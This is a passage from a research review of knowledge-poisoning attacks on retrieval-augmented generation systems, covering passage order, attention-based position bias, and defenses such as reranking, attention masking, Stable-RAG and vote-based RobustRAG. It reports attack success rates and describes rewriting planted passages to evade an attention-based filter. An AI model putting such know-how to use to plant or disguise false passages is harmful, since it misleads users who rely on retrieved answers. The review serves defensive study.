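| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.53 | 71.33 | 71.00 | 71.73 | 70.80 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.80 | 68.00 | 66.73 | 67.33 | 66.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.13 | 69.60 | 69.87 | 69.60 | 69.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.33 | 74.40 | 74.60 | 74.33 | 75.47 |

None of these results differed significantly from random order. Cuconasu and colleagues found only one significant difference, a 2-point gain for Qwen, across all their tests, including those with lists of ten passages and other retrievers.

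Retrieval order may still be slightly worse than the alternatives. It had the lowest or tied-lowest accuracy for all four models with five passages and for three of the four with ten. Inverse order, which puts the top result beside the question, averaged 1.3 points higher across these eight comparisons. For Qwen with five passages, the difference was 2.8 points, or 42 questions. The significance tests compared each order only with random order, so they don't show whether the difference between inverse and retrieval order is real.

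Cuconasu and colleagues argue that order mattered so little because its effects cancel out. A position that gives a relevant passage more influence does the same for a hard distractor, which is often ranked just as high. For Qwen, the "best for evidence" order puts the top result last, beside the question, and the "least distraction" order puts it in the middle. Accuracy differed by less than 1 point between the two orders.

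This explanation is plausible, but the data don't establish it. Order would also make little difference if the list had no relevant passages, or several, so that one was always well placed. It would matter less if the model could answer without the passages. There may also have been little position effect to cancel, since moving a single relevant passage among weak distractors changed Qwen's accuracy by less than 4 points.

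The published results combine all the questions. A direct test would separate them by what the retriever found. About 47 percent of the questions had no hard distractor in the top five. If the effects cancel, order should matter more for those questions, at least when there is a relevant passage to move.

Similar averages can hide changes in individual answers, as in Han and colleagues' study. In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama and Qwen models the same five passages in different orders. The answers varied substantially even when the correct passage stayed first and only the other four moved. *Rank4Gen* (2026) reports that reordering documents greatly changed performance, though all of them were relevant.

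The result may not apply to much longer lists either. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), the same passages produced better answers in a reranker's order than in the original retrieval order, and the advantage was larger when the prompt contained more text. That test had only eight examples, so it is weak evidence.

*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) measured each passage's influence by removing different combinations of passages and checking how the probability of the model's answer changed. When ten retrieved passages were shuffled, the early ones had no advantage, and influence depended on content. The passages averaged only 50 to 90 words, and position might matter more with longer ones.

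Their results also show that highly ranked passages are not always persuasive. With the passages in retrieval order, the model made little use of the top result for 16 to 78 percent of questions, depending on the retriever, model and dataset, and relied more on several lower-ranked passages. Rank and persuasiveness may therefore be less closely linked in practice than in the invented example above, at least for ordinary passages.

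### Planted text in a full pipeline

A planted passage has to get through every stage of retrieval before it can influence an answer. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed altered product descriptions through a product recommendation system. A retriever selected ten products, a language model reranked them, and the top five went to the model that wrote the recommendations. An attack succeeded if the target product was among the three recommended.

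The researchers tested seven attacks on products that had originally ranked tenth. Altering a description could make it match the query less well, and about 20 percent of the altered descriptions dropped out of the retriever's top ten.

Reranking had the opposite effect. To isolate it, Yin and colleagues fixed the ten products and put the altered description last. Reranking the products before the model read all ten raised the success rate by 16.5 points on average. Passing only the top five to the model then lowered it by 4.6 points, because some altered descriptions were still in the bottom half.

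The 16.5-point gain is good evidence that order matters, because the model read the same ten descriptions with and without reranking. For the four attacks that most affected the reranker, the altered description moved from tenth place to about third, and success rose by 25.5 points. The reranker also rearranged the other nine products, which may explain part of the gain. A model choosing three products from a list may treat the order as a recommendation, which it might not do when answering a factual question.

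Other studies found that attacks weaken when systems rerank passages. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three existing attacks on factual questions. The attacks succeeded 84 to 96 percent of the time against a system with only a retriever, but 12 to 37 percent when the system also split documents into small chunks and reranked them. Splitting can separate a false claim from the text that makes it relevant, and rerankers favor passages that answer the question on their own. Because Nie and colleagues added both steps together, their results don't show how much of the drop came from reranking.

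Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, added only a reranker, which they had trained on ordinary documents. The success rate of one version of the PoisonedRAG attack fell from 72.6 percent to 34.8 with one reranker and 31.6 with another. The success rate of plain disinformation fell much less, from 37.0 percent to 27.6 and 30.2. But they also attached the question to every candidate passage before reranking, which removed an advantage that many planted passages rely on. An ordinary reranker, used without this step, might be less effective.

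The starting rank probably explains much of the disagreement about reranking. Yin and colleagues put the altered description in last place, so the reranker could only move it up or leave it there. The passages planted by the attacks in the other two studies tended to get high retriever scores, so a reranker had more room to move them down.

The rerankers also differed. Yin and colleagues used a general-purpose language model that reads the whole list, and text in a product description can influence such a model directly. Nie and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, used smaller models trained to score how relevant a passage is to a question. Product descriptions are also short, so the shopping system did not need to split them.

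All three studies found that some attacks survive reranking. An attack that Nie and colleagues designed for the full pipeline succeeded 89 to 96 percent of the time. In the shopping tests, attacks that added strings of optimized characters succeeded less than 2 percent of the time, while fluent text written by a language model succeeded 40 to 54 percent of the time. Reranking may therefore strengthen the link between rank and persuasiveness, because it removes many crude attacks and leaves convincing ones near the top.

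### Separating exposure from adoption

How often a false passage succeeds depends on how often it reaches each rank and how often the model adopts its claim from there:

P(adoption) = Σ P(passage at r) × P(adoption | passage at r)

The sum covers the ranks r that the system passes to the model, such as 1 to 5. It assumes a single false passage and a model that wouldn't make the claim without it. Summing P(passage at r) over those ranks gives the passage's exposure, the probability that the model receives it. This extends Zhu and colleagues' formula for research agents to individual ranks.

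Suppose the model adopts the claim 55 percent of the time at every rank. If exposure is 50 percent, the overall adoption rate is 27.5 percent. Raising exposure to 90 percent brings the overall rate to 49.5 percent, an increase of 22 points.

Now suppose exposure stays at 90 percent, but the model adopts the claim 50 percent of the time from a middle position and 55 percent from either end. Moving the passage from the middle to an end raises overall adoption from 45 to 49.5 percent. Dekel and colleagues found a similar position effect, about 5 points, for planted passages in a single prompt. In such a system, an attacker would therefore usually gain more from better exposure than from a better position.

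That would not be true everywhere. If exposure were 90 percent, the 26-point effect of first place that Xiao and Yu measured on Claude Opus 5 would add about 23 points.

The shopping tests provide figures for both parts of the formula. Averaged over the two retrievers that Yin and colleagues used, an attack that added a fixed instruction reached the final model in 20.5 percent of trials and succeeded in 14.8 percent, or 72 percent of the trials in which it reached the model. The most successful attack reached the model in 67.5 percent of trials and succeeded in 53.5 percent, or 79 percent of those in which it reached the model. Nearly all of the difference in overall success came from how often each attack reached the model. A third attack succeeded 94 percent of the time when it reached the model, but it was less successful overall than the top attack because it did so in only 43 percent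 of trials.

For true evidence, too, whether the search retrieves it at all seems to matter most. *Re-ranking and Late Interaction Drive Retrieval Quality* (2026) compared ways of searching about 464,000 scientific papers to answer questions. When they found the right paper, all the methods led to answers of similar quality, averaging about 3.8 to 4.0 out of 5. The differences between methods came almost entirely from how often they found it.

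Because of the cutoff, rank affects which passages the model sees, even if the model has no position bias. In the shopping tests, cutting the list from ten to five lowered one attack's success by 17 points because its descriptions were often in the bottom half after reranking.

The formula does not show what causes adoption at each rank. In the invented example at the start of this section, P(adoption | passage at r) is 52 percent at rank 1 and 28 percent at rank 5 only because different passages reach those ranks. Moving a passage from rank 5 to rank 1 would not change its probability of adoption.

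### Exchanging two passages

An experimenter can separate rank from content by swapping two passages in a real list. In the Tacoma Narrows example, the retriever returns F, A, B, C, D, where F gives the wrong year. Swapping F and D produces D, A, B, C, F. The model still reads the same five passages, and only F and D change rank.

The experimenter would do this for many questions and compare how often the model adopts F's claim in each order. If adoption drops when F moves to the bottom, order matters. If it stays the same, the content of top-ranked passages explains why they do more harm. To measure the effect of content, the experimenter would keep the rank fixed and replace F with a false passage that the retriever had ranked lower.

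Swapping a top-ranked false passage with a lower-ranked true one also moves the true passage to the top, which could by itself make the model less likely to adopt the false claim. Repeating the test with an irrelevant passage in place of the true one would show how much this matters. The experiment should also move false passages that the retriever ranked low to the top, because they may be vaguer and benefit less from first place than more direct passages. It should measure how often the model adopts the false claim as well as accuracy, because gains on some questions can cancel out losses on others in the accuracy score.

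Yin and colleagues ran a version of this experiment with products. They swapped the products at ranks 6 and 10, one of which had an altered description, and left the other eight in place. For all seven attacks, the model that wrote the recommendations chose the product with the altered description more often when it was at rank 6. But the reranker placed that product in its top three more often when it started at rank 10. A low position in the reranker's input can therefore help an altered description reach a high position in the final prompt.

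That experiment did not test first place, the rank whose effect is most disputed. Xiao and Yu did swap the first and second results, but they had written the documents and set the original order themselves. None of these studies took false passages that an ordinary retriever had ranked first, swapped them with lower-ranked ones and measured how often the model still adopted the false claims.

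## Whether attention explains the effect of position

In Dekel and colleagues' tests, a planted passage did slightly more harm at either end of the prompt than in the middle. A common explanation is that models give more attention to the ends. Attention is a calculation that sets how much each piece of text contributes to the model's processing of another, and researchers can read its weights directly. The explanation requires both that a passage's position changes the attention it gets and that this attention changes the answer.

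### How attention works

A language model represents each token as a vector and updates all the vectors in a series of layers, often several dozen. Attention is the only step in which information moves from one token to another.

For each token, a layer computes a query, a key and a value, which are also vectors. Roughly, the query represents what the token is looking for, the key represents what a token has to offer, and the value is the information it passes on. The model scores a pair of tokens by taking the dot product of one token's query and the other's key. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Leaving out a scaling constant, the weight that token i gives to token j is

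A_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m)

where the sum covers every token that token i can attend to.

Suppose a model is about to generate the year the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed, and only three tokens matter: "1942" in the false passage, "1940" in a true one, and "bridge". If their scores are 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67, 24 and 9 percent, and the model mixes their values in those proportions. Since the weights add up to 1, more attention to one passage means less for the others. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values.

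Most current language models also have a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Information can therefore pass from earlier passages to later ones, but not back. The model starts its answer from the last token of the prompt, so information from every passage must reach that token, either directly or through the tokens in between.

### Four passages and two layers

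A small example shows how the mask can favor early passages. Each of four passages is a single token that attends equally to itself and every earlier token. After one layer, the fourth token has drawn 25 percent of its input from each passage, so there is no position bias yet.

In the second layer, the fourth position again gives equal weight to all four positions, but their contents have changed. The first position still contains only passage one. The second is half passage one, the third is a third passage one, and the fourth is a quarter passage one. The total share from passage one is therefore

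¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) ≈ 52 percent

Passages two, three and four have shares of 27, 15 and 6 percent. Passage one has the largest share because all the later positions also carry its information.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this result in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. In a model with only masked attention, the first token's share approaches 100 percent as the number of layers grows, regardless of the text.

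Other parts of a model favor nearby text. Many models encode position in a way that lowers attention as the distance between tokens grows. Models also have residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, so a token keeps some of its own content. The table shows how these features change the example. Each row gives the percentage of the last position's input that comes from each source after two layers.

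| Rule in each layer | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Passage 3 | Passage 4 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal attention | 52 | 27 | 15 | 6 | – |
| Attention halves with each step back | 18 | 24 | 29 | 28 | – |
| Half kept from before, half from equal attention | 26 | 19 | 16 | 39 | – |
| Same rule, with a question after the passages | 21 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 36 |
| Half from equal attention, half from the position itself and the one before it, with a question | 25 | 17 | 21 | 25 | 12 |

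A steady decline with distance doesn't produce a U. In the second row, the third passage has the most influence. Wu and colleagues found more generally that the combined effect of the mask and a steady decline peaks at a distance of about t/(e^m − 1) from the last token, where m is the strength of the decline and t is one less than the number of layers. Halving with each step gives m = ln 2, so with two layers the peak is one step back. Adding layers moves the peak toward the start of the prompt, and a steeper decline moves it toward the end.

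Residual connections do produce a U in the third row, but only the last token gets the advantage at the end. In a typical RAG prompt, that token is part of the question or the template. When the example includes a question, as in the fourth row, the question gets the advantage and the last passage has the least influence of the four.

The fifth row has a U-shaped curve among the passages themselves. Half of the attention in that row is spread evenly, which favors the start, and half goes only to the closest text, which favors the end. A real model could have such a mixture if some heads attend broadly and others locally. Small changes in the rules produce a slope, a hump or a U, so the mask and a preference for nearby text can explain a U-shaped curve but don't guarantee one.

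### Architecture or training

The same pattern appears in full-size models, at least in measures of influence. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) predicted each token's influence from the mask, the position encoding and the strength of the residual connections, then compared the predictions with measurements on ten trained models with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters. They measured influence by calculating how much a small change to each input token would alter the probability of the predicted next word.

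The measured profiles were often U-shaped, and the predictions were close to them. On average, the predicted influence would have had to move by 9 percent of the prompt's length to match the measurement, compared with 62 percent for a theory without residual connections. But most of the tests used ordinary web text of 256 tokens, which is shorter than many RAG prompts. Herasimchyk and colleagues also leave the connection to accuracy for future work.

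Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that the U-shaped effect of position exists before a model has learned anything. In a version of Qwen2 with 24 layers and random weights, the first and last of 2,048 tokens had far more influence on the final vector than those in the middle. Removing the position encoding made almost no difference. Training deepened the curve, raising the ratio between its highest and lowest points from about 100 to about 1,000.

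Wu and colleagues' experiments seem to contradict this. They trained small networks to find the label that went with a given item in a list of eight. When the correct item was equally likely to be anywhere in the training lists, the networks favored the start, and networks with more layers favored it more strongly. A U-shaped accuracy curve appeared only when the training data put the correct item at the start or the end.

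The two results may be compatible. Chowdhury's peak at the end is on the final token, which in Wu and colleagues' lists was the query, not the last item. An architecture can strongly favor the end of the prompt without favoring the last passage, as in the fourth row of the table. Training may extend the advantage to earlier tokens, since Chowdhury reports that it covered roughly the last 10 to 15 percent of the tokens in the trained model. In a prompt with five passages of 100 words and a short question, that range would include part of the last passage.

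Salvatore, Wang and Zhang also give training a central role in a 2025 paper on the lost-in-the-middle effect. According to Liu (2026), in *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance*, they argue that the U-shaped pattern is an adaptation to competing demands. Training tasks that require recall of the whole input combine with the causal mask to produce an advantage for the start, while tasks that depend mainly on recent text produce one for the end. The advantage for the start appeared in GPT-2, Llama and recurrent networks but not in T5, whose encoder lets tokens attend in both directions. Recurrent networks usually have no attention mechanism, so attention may not be the only source of position bias.

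### Attention sinks

Models often give very high attention to the first token regardless of its meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. One explanation is that softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head's attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which replacing softmax with a function that allows weights of zero weakened the sinks.

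One explanation for attention sinks is the structure of the mask. The first token is the only one that every other token can draw on, directly or indirectly. When a mask lets all tokens attend to the first several tokens, sinks form on that whole block. When a mask limits each token to a window of recent text, the sink stays on the first token of the sequence rather than on the first token of each window.

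An attention sink at the start of the prompt does not necessarily make the top-ranked passage more influential, because RAG prompts usually begin with instructions and the sink would normally fall on those. A study that averages attention over the first tenth of a prompt could count the sink as attention to early content, although the model may take little information from the tokens there.

### Attention to the correct passage

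Hutter and colleagues recorded attention in Llama 2 and the much smaller TinyLlama while moving the correct passage through the prompt, with 600 questions in each setup. They averaged the attention weights over all heads and all the words of the answer. They looked mainly at the middle layers because the earliest layers attended only to the most recent passage.

With random passages around the correct one, TinyLlama usually attended most to the correct passage when it answered correctly, wherever that passage was, and to the first passage when it answered incorrectly. This would be expected if the model sometimes fails to find the correct passage and relies on the start of the prompt instead.

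Other results fit this explanation less well. Llama 2's attention also followed the correct passage among random ones, but it did not differ between right and wrong answers. TinyLlama gave more attention to the last position with related passages than with random ones, yet it was still more accurate only when the correct passage came first. If attention fully explained accuracy, that extra attention should have raised accuracy when the correct passage was last.

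### Separating position from relevance

A passage can get a lot of attention because it is relevant or because it is in a favored place. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, tried to separate the two. They report that tokens at the start and end of the input get more attention regardless of relevance, and they correct for this with a method that they call calibration. In its simplest form, the idea is that the attention to document d in place k is the sum of two terms:

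attention(d, k) = relevance(d) + bias(k)

Putting a meaningless dummy document in the same place gives an estimate of the bias. Subtracting its attention from the real document's removes the position term:

attention(d, k) − attention(dummy, k) = relevance(d) − relevance(dummy)

Suppose that F, the false passage about the bridge, comes first and gets 30 units of attention, while a dummy passage in the same position gets 22. A true passage in the middle gets 16, and a dummy there gets 5. F gets more attention in total, but subtracting the dummy's attention at each position leaves 11 units for the true passage and 8 for F.

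Hsieh and colleagues report that calibrating attention improved answers in RAG tasks by up to 15 percentage points over existing methods. This suggests that attention was part of the reason for the position bias.

But relevance in this formula doesn't measure truth, so a false passage that answers the question directly might score as high as a true one, or higher. Calibration would remove the advantage F gets from being first, but it would also give more weight to a false passage in the middle. Whether calibration reduces false answers would depend on where false passages usually appear, and an attacker could benefit if that is the middle.

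### Attention to planted passages

Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, measured attention to false passages and did vary their position. They put one planted passage among ten and calculated each passage's share of the attention from the answer:

share(p) = S(p) / (S(1) + … + S(10))

S(p) is the total attention from the words of the answer to passage p. Some tests count only the attention to the 5 or 10 tokens in the passage that receive the most. With ten ordinary passages, the shares were nearly equal, though passages near the end received slightly more. A planted passage received an unusually large share in every position.

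In one example, the question was how many of the six planned central towers of Barcelona's Sagrada Familia were complete. The correct answer was five, but the planted passage gave three, and Llama 2 answered three. The tokens "3", "of" and "6" in the planted passage each got more attention than many of the ordinary passages did in total.

These measurements suggest that a false passage's content affects attention more than its position does. That would fit the small effect of position in Dekel and colleagues' tests. But in the version of Choudhary and colleagues' planted passages based on PoisonedRAG, each passage stated its false claim twice and was about twice as long as an ordinary one, which probably helped it draw attention.

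Attention from the answer's own words is also hard to interpret. Once a model has begun to write "3", it may attend to the passage containing "3" for that reason, so high attention could be partly a result of adopting the claim. Choudhary and colleagues compared the most attended tokens in planted and ordinary passages using only successful attacks, so their comparison can't show whether the model gave as much attention to false passages that it rejected.

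The main success rates combine attacks in which the planted passage's position was random, so they don't show whether attacks succeeded more often at the positions that received slightly more attention.

Results from Choudhary and colleagues suggest that a passage can mislead a model without receiving unusually high attention. They built a filter that removes passages with unusually high attention, then rewrote planted passages to avoid it. The rewritten passages had to produce the false answer while keeping attention more evenly spread. They did so in 10 to 35 percent of cases, depending on the model, dataset and rewriting method. Each figure comes from only 20 questions, chosen mainly because earlier attacks had worked on them.

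### Do attention weights show what caused an answer?

Hutter et al. and Choudhary et al. both warn against treating attention as proof of cause. The example with four passages shows one reason. With equal attention, the last position gives each of the four positions a weight of 25 percent in both layers, but 52 percent of its final input comes from passage one and 6 percent from passage four. Someone who looked only at the last layer's weights would conclude that position had no effect.

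Attention weights leave out the value vectors. A token with a high weight contributes little if its value vector is small or if later steps don't use it. Averaging the weights over heads and layers may also hide the few heads that matter for the answer.

Jung and Wang (2026), in *The Cost of Context*, found a case where attention did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They studied models that answer questions about images, such as X-rays, with the help of retrieved text. Adding an accurate document sometimes turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The text drew attention away from the image, which seemed to explain the errors, but in the model where they compared right and wrong answers, attention to the image was statistically indistinguishable between the two.

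The best reply to this objection is to change the attention and see whether the answer changes, as Hsieh and colleagues' calibration does. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) proposes a related fix, which rescales one component of the model's internal vectors that tracks position. Hutter and colleagues describe it as reducing position bias by modifying attention. In a test from the 2024 paper where models had to look up one of 50 entries in a list, biases in attention closely matched biases in accuracy.

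Jung and Wang also changed attention directly, raising it for the image and lowering it for text in favored positions. They report that this restored correct answers without retraining. Because they made both changes together, the overall result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from correcting position bias. Herasimchyk and colleagues strengthened or weakened the output of the attention layers in six models. In all 24 comparisons, influence shifted toward the start or the end as their theory predicted, but they measured influence rather than answers.

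These experiments make it likely that attention is one of the causes of position bias. For false passages, most of the available evidence is attention weights alone, which are weaker evidence. Hsieh and colleagues tested whether position affects attention and whether attention leads to better answers, but they aimed to help models use relevant text. Choudhary and colleagues tested whether position affects attention for planted passages. Their filter removes passages that receive high attention, but this also removes the passages' text, so the filter's success doesn't show that attention caused the model to adopt the claim.

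A direct test would put the same false passage first, in the middle and last, and measure how often the model adopts its claim in each position. The experimenter would then adjust the model so that the passage got equal attention in all three positions, without changing the passage's text. If the difference in adoption disappeared, attention would explain it. Otherwise, the cause would have to be something else, such as the order in which the model reads the true and false claims.

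Dekel and colleagues came closest to testing this when they blocked attention between passages in prompts that included a planted passage. Blocking closes the indirect routes that favor early passages in the four-passage example, so in theory the effect should shift toward the end. The planted passage had more effect at the end than at the start in a few more configurations with blocking than without it, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

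## Whether reordering or isolating passages protects the answer

If a false passage does more harm in some positions than in others, a system might protect its answers by controlling the order of the passages. In the Tacoma Narrows example, it could move F, the passage with the wrong year, to a position where the model makes less use of it. It could also use a model that gives the same answer in every order, or one that rejects F's claim wherever F appears. A method can achieve one of these aims without the others. For example, if a model answers "1942" in all 120 possible orders of the five passages, order doesn't affect its answer, but the answer is still wrong.

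### Moving a suspect passage

A system that can identify the false passage can drop it. Moving the passage makes sense only if the evidence against it is too weak to justify removal, and the benefit of moving it can't be larger than the effect of position. That effect was only a few points for planted passages in a single prompt, and reordering ordinary search results made almost no difference to accuracy.

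Moving the best passage to a favored position has a similar limit, because a working system would have to guess which passage is best. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Towards Order Fairness*, using Llama 3.2 3B and five documents, only one of them relevant. They knew which document was relevant and compared putting it first with random order. Accuracy rose from 58.7 to 62.5 percent on SearchQA, a set of quiz questions, and from 73.7 to 75.2 percent on SQuAD v2. Putting the document last worked almost as well.

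### Blocking attention between passages

Dekel and colleagues propose a defense that keeps the passages in the same order but changes which ones can influence one another. In an ordinary model, each passage attends to all the earlier ones. That makes sense for continuous text, but retrieved passages are separate documents that may conflict.

Their method, Sparse Document Attention RAG, sets some attention weights to zero. Tokens in a passage can attend only to earlier tokens in the same passage or in the instructions, while tokens in the question and answer can attend to all earlier tokens. The table shows the result for a prompt with F first.

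| Part of the prompt | Attends to, standard | Attends to, masked |
|---|---|---|
| F | Instructions, F | Instructions, F |
| A | Instructions, F, A | Instructions, A |
| D | Instructions, F, A, B, C, D | Instructions, D |
| Question and answer | Everything earlier | Everything earlier |

The model can still compare F with the other passages when it processes the question and writes the answer. The mask is the same in every layer and requires no retraining. Developers need control over the attention calculation to apply it, so they can't use it with a model they reach only through a company's interface.

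The next table gives attack success rates on Natural Questions with one false passage. The Llama figures are for the 8-billion-parameter model with five passages from the dense retriever E5. The averages cover all 18 combinations of model, retriever and list length.

| Place of the false passage | Llama, standard | Llama, masked | Average, standard | Average, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End, beside the question | 45% | 27% | 54.6% | 36.9% |
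| Start | 42% | 28% | 52.6% | 31.8% |
| Random | 41% | 27% | 50.1% | 32.0% |

Masking lowered attack success by 18 to 21 percentage points on average, several times as much as moving the passage to the middle would. The paper's main results show a larger drop, from 41 to 17 percent, for the same Llama setup with the passage at the end, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

Passage order still affected the models' answers with the mask. The average gap between the end and the start grew from 2 points to 5, nearly all because Qwen's gap rose from almost zero to 9 points. Counting the configurations in which the end was worse, as in the previous section, does not show this increase. Llama didn't show the shift toward the end that the four-passage example predicts.

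It is less clear why masking works. Dekel and colleagues argue that a false passage can corrupt the model's internal representation of the true ones. To test this, they took the vectors for one true passage from a run with standard attention and from a run with masking. They then hid all the other passages and measured the probability of the correct answer, which was lower with the vectors from standard attention.

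That explanation can't account for the benefit when the false passage comes last, where the defense helped nearly as much as when it came first. Earlier passages can't attend to the last one even without the defense, so the defense must work there by changing how the false passage attends to the true ones, or how the true ones attend to each other.

Masking reduced attack success much more than it improved accuracy. With the false passage at the end, attack success fell by 18 points, while average accuracy rose from about 23 to 26 percent. Some of the affected responses may have contained the correct answer even without masking. Dekel and colleagues suggest that others changed to a different wrong answer, taken from a true passage or from the model's memory.

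The defense is also weaker against several false passages. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 8B on Natural Questions with ten passages. RAGDefender, an existing filter, uses similarities between documents to remove suspicious ones before the model reads them.

| False passages | No defense | Masking | RAGDefender | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 10% | 18% | 6% |
| 2 | 47% | 24% | 19% | 12% |
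| 3 | 55% | 43% | 20% | 14% |

With three false passages, accuracy was 20 percent both with and without masking, and 38 percent with the filter alone. Masking keeps the false passages from influencing one another, but the model can still use all three when it answers.

To test how masking affects accuracy when there is no attack, Dekel and colleagues used 1,000 HotpotQA questions that require facts from at least two documents, and put only the relevant documents in the prompt. Accuracy fell from 78 to 71 percent for Llama, from 78 to 75 for Qwen and from 79 to 73 for Mistral. The models had been trained with standard attention, so the researchers trained them a little further on 1,000 examples with the mask in place. Accuracy then rose to 92 percent for Llama, 79 for Qwen and 80 for Mistral.

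The fine-tuned models therefore did at least as well as the originals. But much of Llama's gain may come from extra training on HotpotQA, which the originals didn't have. These figures also come from clean prompts, so they don't measure whether the fine-tuned models resist false passages as well as the originals.

### Training a model to ignore order

Two other methods train the model to answer consistently. Stable-RAG, from Zhang and colleagues, first runs the model on all 120 orders of five retrieved documents. To avoid generating 120 answers, it groups the runs by the model's internal vector just before the answer begins and generates one answer from each group.

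Those answers become training examples. If some are right and some wrong, the model learns to prefer the most common right answer to the most common wrong one. If all are wrong but the documents contain the correct answer, it learns to give that answer instead of abstaining. If the documents don't contain it, the model learns to say "I don't know".

Zhang and colleagues kept the correct document in one position and reordered the other four. They measured how often reordering led Llama 3 8B to give a wrong answer, using 1,000 questions from Natural Questions.

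| Place of the correct document | Ordinary RAG | Stable-RAG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 28.3% |
| 2 | 71.4% | 54.7% |
| 3 | 81.9% | 67.3% |
| 4 | 85.5% | 72.6% |
| 5 | 84.4% | 73.0% |

Stable-RAG had lower rates at every position, but reordering still caused many errors, and the position of the correct document still mattered a lot. Average accuracy makes reordering look less harmful because it can hide changes in individual answers. When the researchers shuffled documents from another retriever, accuracy on Natural Questions fell only from 48.1 to 47.2 percent.

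Part of Stable-RAG's gain comes from preference training in general. In the same setup, ordinary RAG scored 40.8 percent, a model with standard preference training 44.8 and Stable-RAG 48.1. Its handling of passage order therefore accounts for a little under half of the gain.

Chu and colleagues show how making answers more consistent can make them less accurate. They asked each question with the documents in eight random orders and calculated two measures besides accuracy. The consistency rate is the share of the eight answers that match the most common answer, averaged over questions. The overconfidence rate is the share that match the most common wrong answer.

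Suppose the bridge fell in 1940, and a model gives that year for five orders of the passages and 1942 for the other three. Its accuracy and consistency are both 62.5 percent, and its overconfidence is 37.5 percent. If training makes it answer "1942" every time, consistency and overconfidence both rise to 100 percent, and accuracy falls to zero.

Something similar happened when models were fine-tuned on eight reordered copies of each example. The table gives results for Llama 3.2 3B on SearchQA as percentages.

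| Training | Accuracy | Consistency | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order per example | 58.7 | 81.2 | 25.9 |
| Eight orders per example | 56.3 | 86.5 | 33.5 |
| DGAO | 62.5 | 84.7 | 25.4 |

Training on eight passage orders made the answers more consistent but less accurate. On SQuAD v2, it made the same model's answers both less consistent and less accurate, with accuracy falling by almost 16 points.

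Their alternative, Dual Group Advantage Optimization (DGAO), uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. Each answer gets a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The training signal is

α(R − b) + (1 − α)(r − R)

where R is the average reward over the eight orders of a question and b is the average over all the questions in the batch. The first part favors questions that the model gets right in most orders, and the second favors the correct answers within each question.

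Chu and colleagues set α to 0.5. At that value R cancels out, leaving ½(r − b), so the signal for an answer depends only on whether it is correct and how well the model did on the whole batch. In effect, DGAO rewards the model for being right in every order, with no separate reward for consistency. That is probably why it avoided the loss of accuracy. But its overconfidence rate hardly improved, so the model still repeated the same wrong answer about as often as before.

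### Reading each passage separately

A system can also remove the effect of order by design. Chen, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *BERAG*, do this for questions about images. Their model reads the question with one document at a time and calculates the probability of each possible next token. The system then takes a weighted average over the documents:

P(next token) = Σ w_k × P(next token | question, document k, answer so far)

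The weights w_k add up to 1. They start from the model's estimate of how relevant each document is, and after each token, the system raises the weights of documents that made that token likely. Since the sum is the same in any order, a document's position cannot affect the answer.

To test the effect of position, Chen and colleagues took 256 questions whose correct document was among the top 20 and moved that document to different parts of the list. Two ordinary models, Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL, lost more than 10 points when the correct document was outside the top four. The BERAG versions scored the same wherever it was placed, which the method guarantees. BERAG needs fine-tuning to work well, but with 50 documents it was about as fast as ordinary RAG or faster, once it dropped documents with very low weights.

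The formula doesn't protect against a false document with a high weight. Suppose the system reads a false document, F, and two correct ones, A and B, with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and treats the year as one token. F gives "1942" a probability of 0.9 and "1940" a probability of 0.1, while A and B give the reverse. The total for "1942" is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, so the false answer is more probable in every order. F's weight then rises to 93 percent for the rest of the answer.

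Results on ordinary documents also show that removing position effects doesn't remove distraction. On InfoSeek, another set of questions about images, increasing the list from 10 to 50 documents raised the share of questions with a correct document from 70 to 80 percent, but the score of the BERAG version of Qwen3-VL fell from 44.7 to 42.2. Position can't explain that loss, so the content of the additional documents must have misled the model.

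The evidence for Stable-RAG, DGAO and BERAG comes from clean or noisy prompts, not attacks. Zhang et al. and Chen et al. used ordinary retrieved documents, and Chu et al. combined one relevant document with four irrelevant ones. Zhang et al. warn that their system may repeat or amplify errors in its sources.

Making a model ignore passage order would probably do very little by itself to protect against planted passages. In the position tests, Llama 8B gave the attacker's answer nearly half the time wherever the planted passage was. A version that ignored order but was just as easily misled would give that answer at about the same rate. The attacker would lose only the small advantage of choosing a good position.

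### Giving each passage one vote

RobustRAG, introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), also separates the passages, but it limits how much any of them can contribute. The model answers from each passage alone, and RobustRAG then combines the answers. The simplest version, for multiple-choice questions, picks the answer with the most votes.

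Suppose a system retrieves ten passages about the bridge and an attacker controls one. Of the other nine, five lead the model to answer "1940", three lead it to answer "1950", and one gives no answer. The attacker can add a fourth vote for "1950" or cast one vote for "1942", but neither answer would beat the five votes for "1940". The system therefore answers "1940" whatever the planted passage contains and wherever it ranks.

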